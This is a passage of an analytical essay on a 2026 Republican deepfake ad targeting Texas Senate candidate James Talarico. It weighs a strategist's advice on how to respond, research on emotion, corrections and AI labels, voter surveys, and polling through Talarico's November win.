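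A general label rule is probably the safest option in court, though a judge could still strike it down. Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because it imposed its labels on satirists and on candidates' videos of themselves rather than on deceptive content in general. He also held that compulsory labels on political speech face strict scrutiny, which a general rule might also fail. A requirement limited to campaigns and party committees would have a better chance, since they must already state who paid for many of their ads. The NRSC could have complied by enlarging two words in the corner of the screen, without changing the fake Talarico's script.

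## The Bulwark's argument for answering with authenticity

No new law could have helped Talarico in March, so his campaign needed its own answer to the ad. Max Flugrath proposed one the following week in an opinion piece for The Bulwark, a news site founded by anti-Trump conservatives. Flugrath is a Democratic strategist who directs communications at Fair Fight Action, a voting-rights group, and has worked on campaigns in Georgia and Florida. He advised Democrats to show the real candidate as often as possible, to stand by the posts, and not to spend time fact-checking the fake.

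### How the ad makes a candidate seem strange

Flugrath calls the ad a "psyop", short for psychological operation, and thinks the NRSC hoped to "turn conviction into cringe". In his view, the NRSC wanted to make Talarico, who comes across as a normal teacher, seem slightly "off" to viewers, rather than to debate his ideas. The text over his mouth makes his face harder to read, and the echoes of "white men" and "pronouns" mark him as culturally suspect. The scream at the end makes his memory of the 2004 women's march sound like an embarrassing failure.

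This is a good description of how the ad feels, though he is guessing at some of the motives. The text may cover the mouth just to hide poor lip-syncing. He also leaves out the best evidence for his reading, the six invented remarks. One of them, "Oh I love this one too!", adds nothing to what Talarico wrote about pronouns but changes the tone.

He thinks such ads work well only if voters never see "the true candidate in action", so he argues that Talarico's campaign should keep putting out real footage of the candidate taking questions at town halls, arguing on Fox News or quoting scripture against a bill to put the Ten Commandments in every classroom. He also thinks Talarico should embrace the posts, because the NRSC had in effect "cut a trailer for Talarico's core values".

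That last point fits badly with the diagnosis. If the echo and the scream affect viewers more than the words do, most viewers will come away with a sense of strangeness rather than Talarico's moral message. The ad could work as a trailer for people who already agree with him, but he didn't need to worry about those voters.

### Westen's theory of the emotional voter

Flugrath draws on *The Political Brain* (2007) by Drew Westen, a psychologist at Emory University and a lifelong Democrat. Westen argues that people vote first on their feelings toward the parties, then on their feelings toward the candidates, and only if still undecided on their feelings about policy. Flugrath infers that music, voice and framing make an impression before any argument does. Westen's order also partly weakens the case for Flugrath's remedy, because a likeable candidate matters less than party, and Texas had elected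 Republicans statewide for three decades.

In 2004 Westen and his colleagues scanned the brains of committed Democrats and Republicans who were considering contradictory statements attributed to George W. Bush, John Kerry or a neutral man. Partisans denied their own candidate's contradictions but readily spotted the opponent's, according to *RATS, We Should Have Used Clinton* (Weinberger and Westen, 2008). Circuits that process emotion were active, while those associated with reasoning were relatively inactive. Westen also used people's feelings to predict whether they thought Bill Clinton should be impeached. Adding what they knew about the case and the constitutional rules improved the predictions by only three percent, the Association for Psychological Science reports.

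Both findings concern famous politicians people already felt strongly about. They suggest that a loyal Republican would enjoy the Talarico ad and a loyal Democrat would dismiss it, but they are less informative about how a Texan who had barely heard of him would react. Feelings are also hard to separate from policy, because people may dislike a party for what it does. They aren't the opposite of reason either, as Cohen (2007) notes in *Counseling Democrats To Go For the Gut*, because the neurologist Antonio Damasio has shown that the brain's emotional systems are essential to logical thinking.

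Weinberger and Westen's own experiment comes closer to the case of an unfamiliar candidate. It grew out of a Republican ad from 2000 that briefly flashed the word "RATS", which Flugrath cites as a forerunner of the NRSC's ad. The psychologists showed 91 people online a photograph of an unknown young man in a shirt and tie, just after flashing RATS, STAR, ARAB or XXXX too faintly and quickly for them to identify.

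The hidden word made people in the RATS group feel more disgust, anger and suspicion toward the man than the others felt. Their positive ratings, which included the statement "I would vote for this candidate", did not change measurably. But with fewer than 25 people per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in willingness to vote for him.

Weinberger and Westen caution that their participants knew they were in a study, unlike people watching television. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of this kind, so a small experiment like theirs calls for particular caution. The experiment is also only loosely comparable to the Talarico ad, because anyone with the sound on can hear the ad's second voice. Flugrath's other example, a 1988 ad, is closer. It was about Willie Horton, a Black murderer who committed further crimes while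 on furlough from prison. Political scientists still disagree about how much such coded messages change people's opinions.

The modest version of the theory, that tone affects first impressions, is believable and fits the Talarico ad well. But it doesn't follow that facts are useless in a reply.

Flugrath also simplifies Westen's practical advice by summing it up as "skip fact-checks and counterpunch with character". Westen did tell candidates to let voters know who they are, according to Carol Clark's *Drew Westen’s ‘Political Brain’ gets Democratic candidates thinking* (2007), but by counterpunching he meant attacking the opponent's character. In the reply he drafted for Al Gore's 2000 debate with Bush, Gore accuses Bush of using his father's connections to avoid fighting in Vietnam and calls him a coward. Westen also considered it always a mistake to stay silent under attack. In Parvin's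 *Professor at the Polls* (2007), he warns that a party that makes no effort to influence what voters think leaves the job to its opponents. Talarico's attacks on Paxton in the autumn were closer to Westen's advice than a stream of town-hall videos would have been.

### A poll, a Florida election and a popular post

Flugrath cites a poll about the government shutdown as evidence that these videos fail with ordinary voters. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from 24 to 28 October 2025, a week after the NRSC posted its Schumer deepfake, and found that 52% blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown, while 42% blamed Democrats.

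The Fiscal Times' *Trump's Disapproval Hits New High as More Voters Blame GOP for Shutdown* (2025) reports the same figures but adds that the share of voters blaming Democrats was higher than in any other shutdown in the past 30 years, a detail Flugrath omits. Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster who ran the survey with a Democratic colleague, told NBC News that blaming Republicans was "the default for people". One would therefore expect a majority to blame Republicans whether or not the video had worked.

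A comparison over time is more useful, and it slightly favours the NRSC. Ipsos (2025) lists two polls, from 1 October and 24 to 28 October, that asked who was mainly responsible for the shutdown. The share blaming Democrats rose from 30% to 33%, while the share blaming Trump and the Republicans fell from 47% to 45%. These changes don't prove that the committee succeeded, because they are small and nearly four weeks of shutdown news came between the polls, but by Flugrath's method it could claim that they do.

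No national poll could have settled the matter. The NRSC boasted of about 1.7 million views, and the United States has well over 150 million registered voters. Even if every view had come from a different voter and changed that voter's mind, the national figures would have moved by about one percentage point, which is within the NBC poll's 3.1-point margin of error.

Flugrath also cites Nikki Fried, whom he worked for in 2018 when she was a first-time candidate for Florida agriculture commissioner. She campaigned on protecting natural lands and waterways, fixing background checks for concealed-weapon permits, and helping medical marijuana patients and hemp growers. She was the only Democrat to win statewide that year. Flugrath attributes her win to "showing up as who she was" and working on problems that people felt.

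Fried won by 6,753 votes out of more than eight million. Andrew Gillum, the Democratic candidate for governor, and Senator Bill Nelson, also a Democrat, each received more votes than she did that day but lost to opponents who received even more. Her manner may well have helped her, but so might a weaker opponent or the absence of an incumbent, and her margin of less than a tenth of a percentage point is too small to show which made the difference. She also ran years before campaigns began using deepfakes, so her win can support a general belief in authentic candidates but doesn't show whether authenticity works as a reply to a deepfake.

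The only example that involves Talarico himself is his post "I approve this message", which responded to a real video, not the deepfake. AlterNet's *GOP attack on Texas Democrat collapses* explains that the Senate Republicans' account on X had posted the video, apparently on 10 March, the day before the deepfake came out. It shows him telling a church congregation, "Christ is the immigrant deported without due process." Talarico reposted the clip with the phrase, which candidates use to endorse their own ads.

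Flugrath writes that this post "outperformed theirs sixfold", without saying whether he counted views, likes or something else. The figure reflects the size and loyalty of Talarico's following as well as the quality of the reply, so comparing the post with his others that week would have been fairer. Attention also doesn't prove agreement. Liberal Currents' *Right-Wing Attacks on James Talarico* describes many hostile replies and reposts around the Republican clip, including one that called Talarico's words blasphemy, so the NRSC's post had evidently reached its intended audience too.

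The post does show that Talarico could turn an attack into something his supporters were eager to share. This was safe because the clip was real and he was proud of what he said in it. If he had put the same four words above the deepfake, he would also have been approving its line "So true, so true".

### Reaching the people who saw the fake

Flugrath acknowledges that Talarico's strong social media team gave him an advantage, and it was a very large one. Viral videos had carried him to the nomination, according to *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani with viral video star Senate candidate* (Cooper, 2026). In February, CBS lawyers kept Stephen Colbert from broadcasting an interview with him. The interview then drew more than nine million views on YouTube by AlterNet's count, and his campaign raised over $2.5 million within a day. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*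 (Cobler, 2026) places the race among the country's most expensive Senate campaigns.

A candidate for mayor has nothing like this. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) mentions one in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat. Losing candidates are poor judges of why they lost, and the same paper cites research in which deepfakes were more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change views of a particular candidate. Still, a strange video could have more influence when voters know almost nothing else about someone, just as participants in the RATS experiment knew the man only by his face. Flugrath's advice is therefore least useful to little-known candidates, whom a fake could harm most.

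Even with nine million views, the Colbert interview may not have reached many of the voters Talarico needs. People who seek out such an interview mostly don't need persuading, and many of them don't live in Texas. Social media feeds tend to show people more of what they already watch, so a conservative voter who saw the deepfake on X might never come across the town hall. Flugrath plays down the NRSC's videos as "a very online phenomenon", but much of his remedy is online as well. Such videos can also influence people who aren't heavy internet users. The Utah experiment, in which AI speakers moved opinion about as much as real ones, used a representative sample of US citizens, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

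Being open on camera also gives opponents material. Republicans found theirs in what Cooper calls "years of candid on-camera musings". A candidate who follows Flugrath's advice adds new footage every week, which opponents can clip or use in a deepfake. Openness was probably worth the risk for someone as fluent as Talarico, but a clumsier speaker might do better with fewer videos.

### Standing by posts that most voters dislike

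Embracing a post helps only with voters who share the view or respect the conviction behind it. On transgender issues, Talarico could not count on a majority. *Why Republicans are focusing on transgender issues in competitive 2026 campaigns* (McCullough, 2026) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 69% of US adults said transgender athletes should play only on teams that match their birth sex. In research by the Pew Research Center, 56% supported banning transition-related medical care for minors.

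Talarico said "God is non-binary" in a speech against a bill on this question of school sports. Anyone who proudly repeats the line invites voters to ask about the bill. Most Americans disagree with him on that issue, and Texans probably disagree even more.

Some of the polling is better for Flugrath, though. McCullough also reports a Fox News poll in which voters trusted Democrats over Republicans on transgender issues by 13 points. A voter can support limits in school sports and still find Republican ads on the subject cruel or obsessive. Talarico could also more easily defend his post about pronouns on business cards, because its point was to make trans people feel welcome, and neither the Gallup nor the Pew question was about that.

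Lanae Erickson of the center-left think tank Third Way told McCullough that voters may think candidates who stay silent hold extreme views on social issues generally. She wanted Democrats to explain their own positions. This supports Flugrath's case for answering, but a candidate can explain a position without approving every old statement about it.

Adam Hamilton, a Methodist pastor and the Democratic Senate candidate in Kansas, explained his position after an ad spliced together separate sentences from an interview. His spokesman said that Hamilton did not think girls should "compete against boys" or that children should have gender surgery, and added that nobody should demean "a small and vulnerable group of people just to score political points". Talarico took a similar approach. He had already admitted that some of his old statements "missed the mark", and by June he was opposing surgery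 for minors while still defending trans people's dignity, the principle Flugrath admired.

Talarico's victory over Paxton in November can't show which approach was better. In *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, Radcliffe (2026) gives much of the credit to how Talarico presented his faith, which is close to what Flugrath recommended, but also mentions Republicans who were uneasy about Paxton's scandals.

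### What a correction can do

Some research supports Flugrath's doubt that fact-checking is enough. Clark and Lewandowsky found that about half of viewers still relied on a fake confession after a specific warning. In a 2010 paper cited in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Lewandowsky, Ecker and Tang similarly found that explicit warnings reduced the influence of misinformation but did not eliminate it. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), the political scientist Emily Thorson found that participants who accepted a correction of a damaging claim about a candidate still thought less of him.

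But the same experiments are also a good reason to fact-check the deepfake. The warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment cut the share of viewers who relied on the confession by almost half, and few campaign tactics are likely to have an effect close to that size. A correction in a news story would help voters less than a warning just before the video helped these participants, but it would require little from the campaign. The campaign could leave most of the checking to reporters, as it largely did in March, and keep the candidate's time for other things.

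A rebuttal may work mainly by hurting the attacker. *Effects of Negative Political Advertising* (1985), an experiment by Gina Garramone, found that when the target of an attack ad replied, viewers thought worse of the opponent but no better of the target. This backlash was weaker when an independent group sponsored the ad. If deepfakes work the same way, Talarico had more to gain from replying fiercely to Paxton's own deepfake in September than to the NRSC's in March.

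Talarico could have answered the March ad with a short video that combined Flugrath's approach with a correction. He could have read the five posts himself, said which he would put differently now, and pointed out that the NRSC had written the other six lines. Voters would have seen the real man and heard his tone of voice, and the video would have addressed the lines he never wrote. But it would also have repeated "God is non-binary" to people who had not heard it, so the campaign had a reason to hesitate.

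Showing the real candidate carries no such risk, and it may work best before an attack. In experiments, people believed false election rumours less if they had been warned in advance. Familiarity with a candidate could offer similar protection, since viewers who know how Talarico talks can compare the fake with the real man. The NRSC released its ad eight days after the primary, when many Texans who would vote in November had not yet seen much of him.

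## How voters reacted, online and in surveys

Researchers call it a backlash effect when an attack costs the attacker support or wins sympathy for the target. In March, some of Talarico's admirers hoped the NRSC's deepfake had caused one. The online evidence of a backlash is anecdotal, consisting of scattered friendly comments that nobody seems to have counted or traced to voters in Texas.

### Comments under the news

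One example of the online reaction is a 15 March thread on a small technology forum, where 14 people wrote 18 comments on the opening part of CNN's article about the ad. Three commenters openly favoured Talarico. One hoped the coverage would help him as much as the fuss over the Colbert interview had, another thought he had a good chance of winning, and the third wanted him to stop apologizing for "God is non-binary", which the commenter considered a great statement. Most of the others complained about Republicans or argued over who falls for fakes, and one suggested deepfaking some Republicans in return.

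None of the 14 said they lived in Texas or that the ad had changed their opinion of Talarico. They were discussing an article whose first sentence called the figure fake, so they may have reacted differently from someone who saw the video on its own.

A thousand such comments would not be much better, because people who bother to comment tend to feel strongly and may not live in Texas. The forum also matters, because people gather where others agree with them. In the same week, many replies to the Republicans' clip of Talarico's church speech were hostile. When the forum's users argued about this problem, one treated the upvotes on another AI-generated item as a count of the people who had believed it, and a second mocked the idea that upvotes were science.

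The thread also fits the NRSC's view, which Dale described, that outrage and news coverage spread an ad's message. Whoever posted the article passed on the committee's line about "James Talarico's own words" to new readers. One of them then repeated "God is non-binary", which the posted text had not quoted. But these readers mostly disliked the NRSC already, and the one who repeated the line approved of it. Extra attention helps an attacker only when it reaches people who can vote in the race and might be put off by the message. The ad could have reached such voters elsewhere and damaged Talarico with them, even though it won him sympathy in this thread.

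The NRSC may not have been aiming mainly at undecided voters. FiftyPlusOne (2026), a site that tracks polls, suggested in June that campaigns make AI videos largely so that friendly influencers will share them, which can bring in donations and followers, though the writer admitted this was speculation. This explanation fits the singing Talarico ad only partly, since the group behind that ad also paid to run it in Texas. The March ad is a better match because it was a long online video from a national committee that had boasted of the free views its Schumer deepfake received.

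### What voters call unacceptable

Surveys are better evidence than comments because pollsters try to question a cross-section of the public. Americans were already wary of AI in politics before the NRSC released the ad. According to FiftyPlusOne, 85% of respondents in a Marist University poll on 2–4 March expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

The survey closest to the Talarico case came in October from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports its main results. The pollsters asked 1,568 likely voters whether various uses of AI by campaigns were acceptable, with and without a notice disclosing the AI.

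| Use of AI by a campaign | Unacceptable without a notice | Unacceptable with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Agreement of 95% is rare in American politics, and it partly reflects the wording here. The question stated outright that the opponent never said the words, and hardly anyone will defend that in the abstract. The second column is more informative. The NRSC cited its AI label as part of its defence, but a label changed the minds of only about two voters in a hundred. Sarah Kreps thought campaigns were starting to treat AI as something they could use openly if they told viewers, but most of these respondents would still reject a labelled deepfake of an opponent.

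The survey result applies directly to the six invented remarks but less clearly to the rest of the ad, because Talarico did write the posts and Greenwood reports no question about deepfakes of opponents reading their own words. A voter who accepted the NRSC's account of the ad could agree with the 95% and still see nothing wrong with the video.

The foundation has ties to people who make campaign ads, so its motives matter. Some of the association's members produce deepfakes, so the foundation had no obvious reason to exaggerate voters' dislike of them. But consultants have to comply with laws on AI labels, and a finding that labels do little to reassure voters is useful to anyone who wants fewer of those laws.

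Consultants are more tolerant of AI ads than voters are. FiftyPlusOne cites a separate 2026 AAPC survey in which 68% of Republican consultants, 56% of Democratic consultants and 41% of nonpartisan consultants thought it ethical to produce an ad entirely with AI if the campaign disclosed it. That question covered all AI ads, including harmless ones. Consultants were more worried about deepfakes, which 65% put among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns.

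Another survey, *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026), reported in October that 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. This figure is hard to interpret. People can report being fooled only if they later found out, so anyone a deepfake fooled completely would have answered no. Others may have counted a moment's confusion as being fooled. The figure also covers every AI ad of the season, and nobody can say how much the NRSC's video contributed.

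### From disapproval to votes

Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, told Greenwood that campaigns still aim "to get to 50 percent plus one", and that the question is whether AI helps them get there. Voters' disapproval doesn't show whether it does, because they put up with many things they dislike from a candidate whose party they support.

Ken Paxton put his name to a deepfake that altered Talarico's words, and he still won 43% of the Texas vote in November. If Texans resembled the AAPC's national sample, at most 5% of them were willing to accept that tactic. Even if all of them voted for Paxton, nearly nine in ten of his voters would have called it unacceptable. Many of those voters had probably never seen the deepfake, or believed that Talarico had said all of it. Others presumably cared more about the border, or about keeping a Republican in the seat.

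Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) includes a May survey that asked 1,000 people how they would react if they learned that a campaign had used AI to write materials such as websites, advertising and scripts for canvassers. About 45% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 44% said it would make no difference, and 11% said they would be more likely to. The question was about AI writing, and people dislike deepfakes more. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you would turn against a candidate. Some of the 45% would never have voted for that candidate, and others would still have voted for them.

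### A mock ad with and without a label

The AAPC's foundation also ran an experiment, separate from its October survey. The foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* calls it the first controlled study of its kind led by practitioners, who wanted ads that looked like those in real campaigns. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the team made an ad in which an invented mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. They then made a second version with the same script, but used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions.

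Different people saw each version with or without the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." They recorded their reactions moment by moment as they watched. Approval of the message fell sharply when the label appeared, even in the version that contained no AI. Viewers then paid closer attention and judged the ad more harshly. People more familiar with technology were less likely to say that the label had reduced their trust.

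FiftyPlusOne applied this finding to the singing ad, arguing that an AI video about how much Talarico loves trans children might make voters more sceptical that he does. But the drop in approval was tied to the label, and the singing ad didn't have one. Viewers could tell it was fake from the costume and the song, but the results from the mock mayoral ad don't show how they would respond to those cues.

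The March ad had an AI label, in small, faint type in the corner. In the experiment, larger type reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice the smaller type. The NRSC may therefore have avoided most of the loss of trust. A committee that wanted to be able to say it had labelled the ad, without losing credibility, would choose about that size, but nothing shows that the NRSC chose it for this reason.

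If viewers had noticed the label, they might also have distrusted the whole video and concluded that Talarico never wrote the posts. He did write them, so this mistake would have helped him.

The mock ad also differed from the Talarico ad in showing a fake version of its sponsor's own candidate. Viewers who felt deceived knew to blame that candidate, who was on the ballot.

### Does the attacker pay?

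In the best-known experiment on AI labels in attack ads, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed more than 1,000 people political ads by fictional candidates, some with AI labels and some without. Participants rated how trustworthy the candidates were, how truthful the ads were, and how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Slashdot, a technology news site, summarised the study.

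Labels hurt candidates in general, whether the ad used AI deceptively or harmlessly. In attack ads, they hurt the attacker more than the target, which the researchers called a "backfire effect". This is half of what Talarico's sympathisers hoped for. A label that hurts the attacker more can improve the target's position in a two-person race without making anyone feel sorry for him or like him better.

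The candidates were also fictional, so voters had no history with them. A Texan who had voted Republican for 20 years had much more than one labelled ad to base a decision on, so the effect on real votes was probably smaller.

Using AI doesn't seem to weaken an ad by itself. AAPC's *October 17 2024 Advocacy News* (2024) reports the New York result alongside research by Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns. Higher Ground Labs found that teams skilled with AI made ads just as persuasive as ads made without it. Together with the mock mayoral ad, this suggests that the penalty depends on viewers noticing that a campaign used AI, and perhaps on their feeling tricked.

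The March ad came from the NRSC, which was not on any ballot. Garramone's older experiment found a weaker backlash when an independent group sponsored the attack. Even a strong backlash would have hurt Paxton in November only if voters held him responsible for an ad by a committee that had wanted Cornyn as the nominee. Paxton's own deepfake in September was much more likely to provoke a backlash against him.

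### The polls before and after 11 March

Pollsters had been asking Texans about a race between Talarico and Paxton since the previous autumn. The table lists some of the 2026 polls. Public Policy Polling and Impact Research work for Democrats.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Talarico | Paxton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | 10–12 January | 46% | 46% |
| University of Houston and YouGov | 20–31 January | 44% | 46% |
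| Public Policy Polling | 4–5 March | 47% | 45% |
| Impact Research | 12–17 March | 44% | 43% |
| University of Texas | 10–20 April | 42% | 34% |
| Public Policy Polling | 22–23 May | 45% | 38% |
| University of Texas | 5–12 June | 42% | 43% |
| University of Texas | 5–13 August | 42% | 39% |
| Emerson College | 9–10 August | 46% | 47% |
| Univision and YouGov | 27 August – 4 September | 48% | 43% |

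The two March polls are the closest ones before and after the ad. Talarico was three points lower in the later one, but each poll had a margin of error of between three and about four points, so the drop could easily be chance rather than an effect of the ad. Paxton was also two points lower, and Impact Research offered a Libertarian, who took 5%.

Comparing polls by the same firm is safer. Between early March and late May, Public Policy Polling's figure for Talarico fell from 47% to 45%, while Paxton's fell from 45% to 38%. Talarico's lead grew from two points to seven because Paxton lost support. Cornyn's campaign was spending heavily on attacks against Paxton in those weeks, which explains Paxton's fall better than resentment of the deepfake, which Cornyn's allies made.

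University of Texas polls put Talarico at 42% in April, June and August, while Paxton rose from 34% to 43% and then fell to 39%. Paxton's rise came after the runoff, when some Republicans who had preferred Cornyn presumably began to support him. Talarico's numbers show no apparent response to the deepfakes, though gains and losses could have cancelled out.

By September, The Advocate was citing the last three polls in the table as the reason Trump's super PAC planned to spend at least $10 million in Texas. The polls ranged from a one-point Paxton lead to a five-point Talarico lead, and the race was still close when Paxton released his own deepfake.

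### Talarico's win

On 3 November Talarico beat Paxton by 12.1 percentage points, with 5,447,080 votes (55.1%) to Paxton's 4,250,704 (43.0%). The final polling averages had put Talarico only about three points ahead. Polls that missed the margin by almost nine points could hardly have detected an effect of one or two points from a single online ad in March.

The vote count doesn't show whether the deepfakes hurt or helped Talarico. Republicans and their allies used AI against him for eight months, and Axios was already calling him a frequent target of the practice in June. He won by more than anyone expected, but without the ads he might have won by 13 points, or by 11.

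Much of the margin had nothing to do with Talarico. Democrats gained nine Senate seats nationwide and won every statewide office on the ballot in Texas. In CNN's exit poll, 59% of Texas voters disapproved of Trump's performance, and 89% of them voted for Talarico. Radcliffe also points to immigration raids, which seem to have turned some Hispanic and suburban voters against Republicans on an issue the party expected to win.

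The other Texas races give a rough idea of how much of Talarico's margin was specific to his race. Democrats won the contests for governor, lieutenant governor, attorney general and comptroller by between 5 and 7 points, and Talarico's margin was 5 to 7 points larger than theirs. He received about 214,000 more votes than Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship. Paxton received about 275,000 fewer than Greg Abbott, the Republican governor Hinojosa defeated, so Paxton's weakness compared with Abbott accounts for the larger part of the difference.

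There were many reasons for that weakness, and Republican leaders had worried about it before the runoff, as Cobler notes. Radcliffe mentions Paxton's impeachment and his wife's filing for divorce, which cited adultery. Those 5 to 7 points reflect any backlash against the deepfakes and any damage they did to Talarico, along with his talent as a campaigner and everything else that set this race apart.

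The March ad was also small compared with the sums raised for the race. According to Radcliffe, the main super PAC supporting Talarico had raised about $88 million by mid-October. Elon Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which later used much of it to help Paxton. By the time Texans voted, most had probably seen dozens of ads about both men, and some had seen later deepfakes far more extreme than the first.

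### An experiment that could have measured the effect

Researchers could have tested the ad in the spring, before the later ones confused matters. They would have recruited Texas voters, asked them about the race, and assigned each person at random to watch one of four things:

- an unrelated video of the same length
- the five posts as text over a photograph of Talarico
- the deepfake reading the posts, with the six invented remarks cut out
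- the full ad

If people who read the posts over a photograph supported Talarico less than people who saw the unrelated video, the cause would be what he wrote, as the NRSC maintains. If the shortened deepfake hurt him more than the posts over the photograph did, Hany Farid would be right that watching a candidate read a post "lands differently". Any additional harm from the full ad would come from the invented remarks. If there were a backlash, people who saw the full ad would like Talarico more, or the Republicans less, than people who read the posts over the photograph.

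The researchers would also need to ask participants which sentences Talarico really said, and to repeat the questions about the race some weeks later, since an impression from one video may fade quickly. They could add a version with a large AI label to see whether the faint one made a difference.

Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between two groups, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need nearly 1,600 people in each group. For a two-point difference, which could decide a close election, they need about 9,800 in each group, or more than 39,000 across all four. They need fewer if they also ask people about the race beforehand, because they can then compare each person's later answer with the earlier one.

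People in an experiment also watch a video to the end, which people scrolling through X often don't. The NRSC could have avoided that problem by advertising the video in a random half of the state's ZIP codes and polling voters in both halves. It had the video, the budget and a reason to want the results. The source who defended the ad to Dale called AI "consistently effective", but Dale mentioned no test supporting that description in his article.
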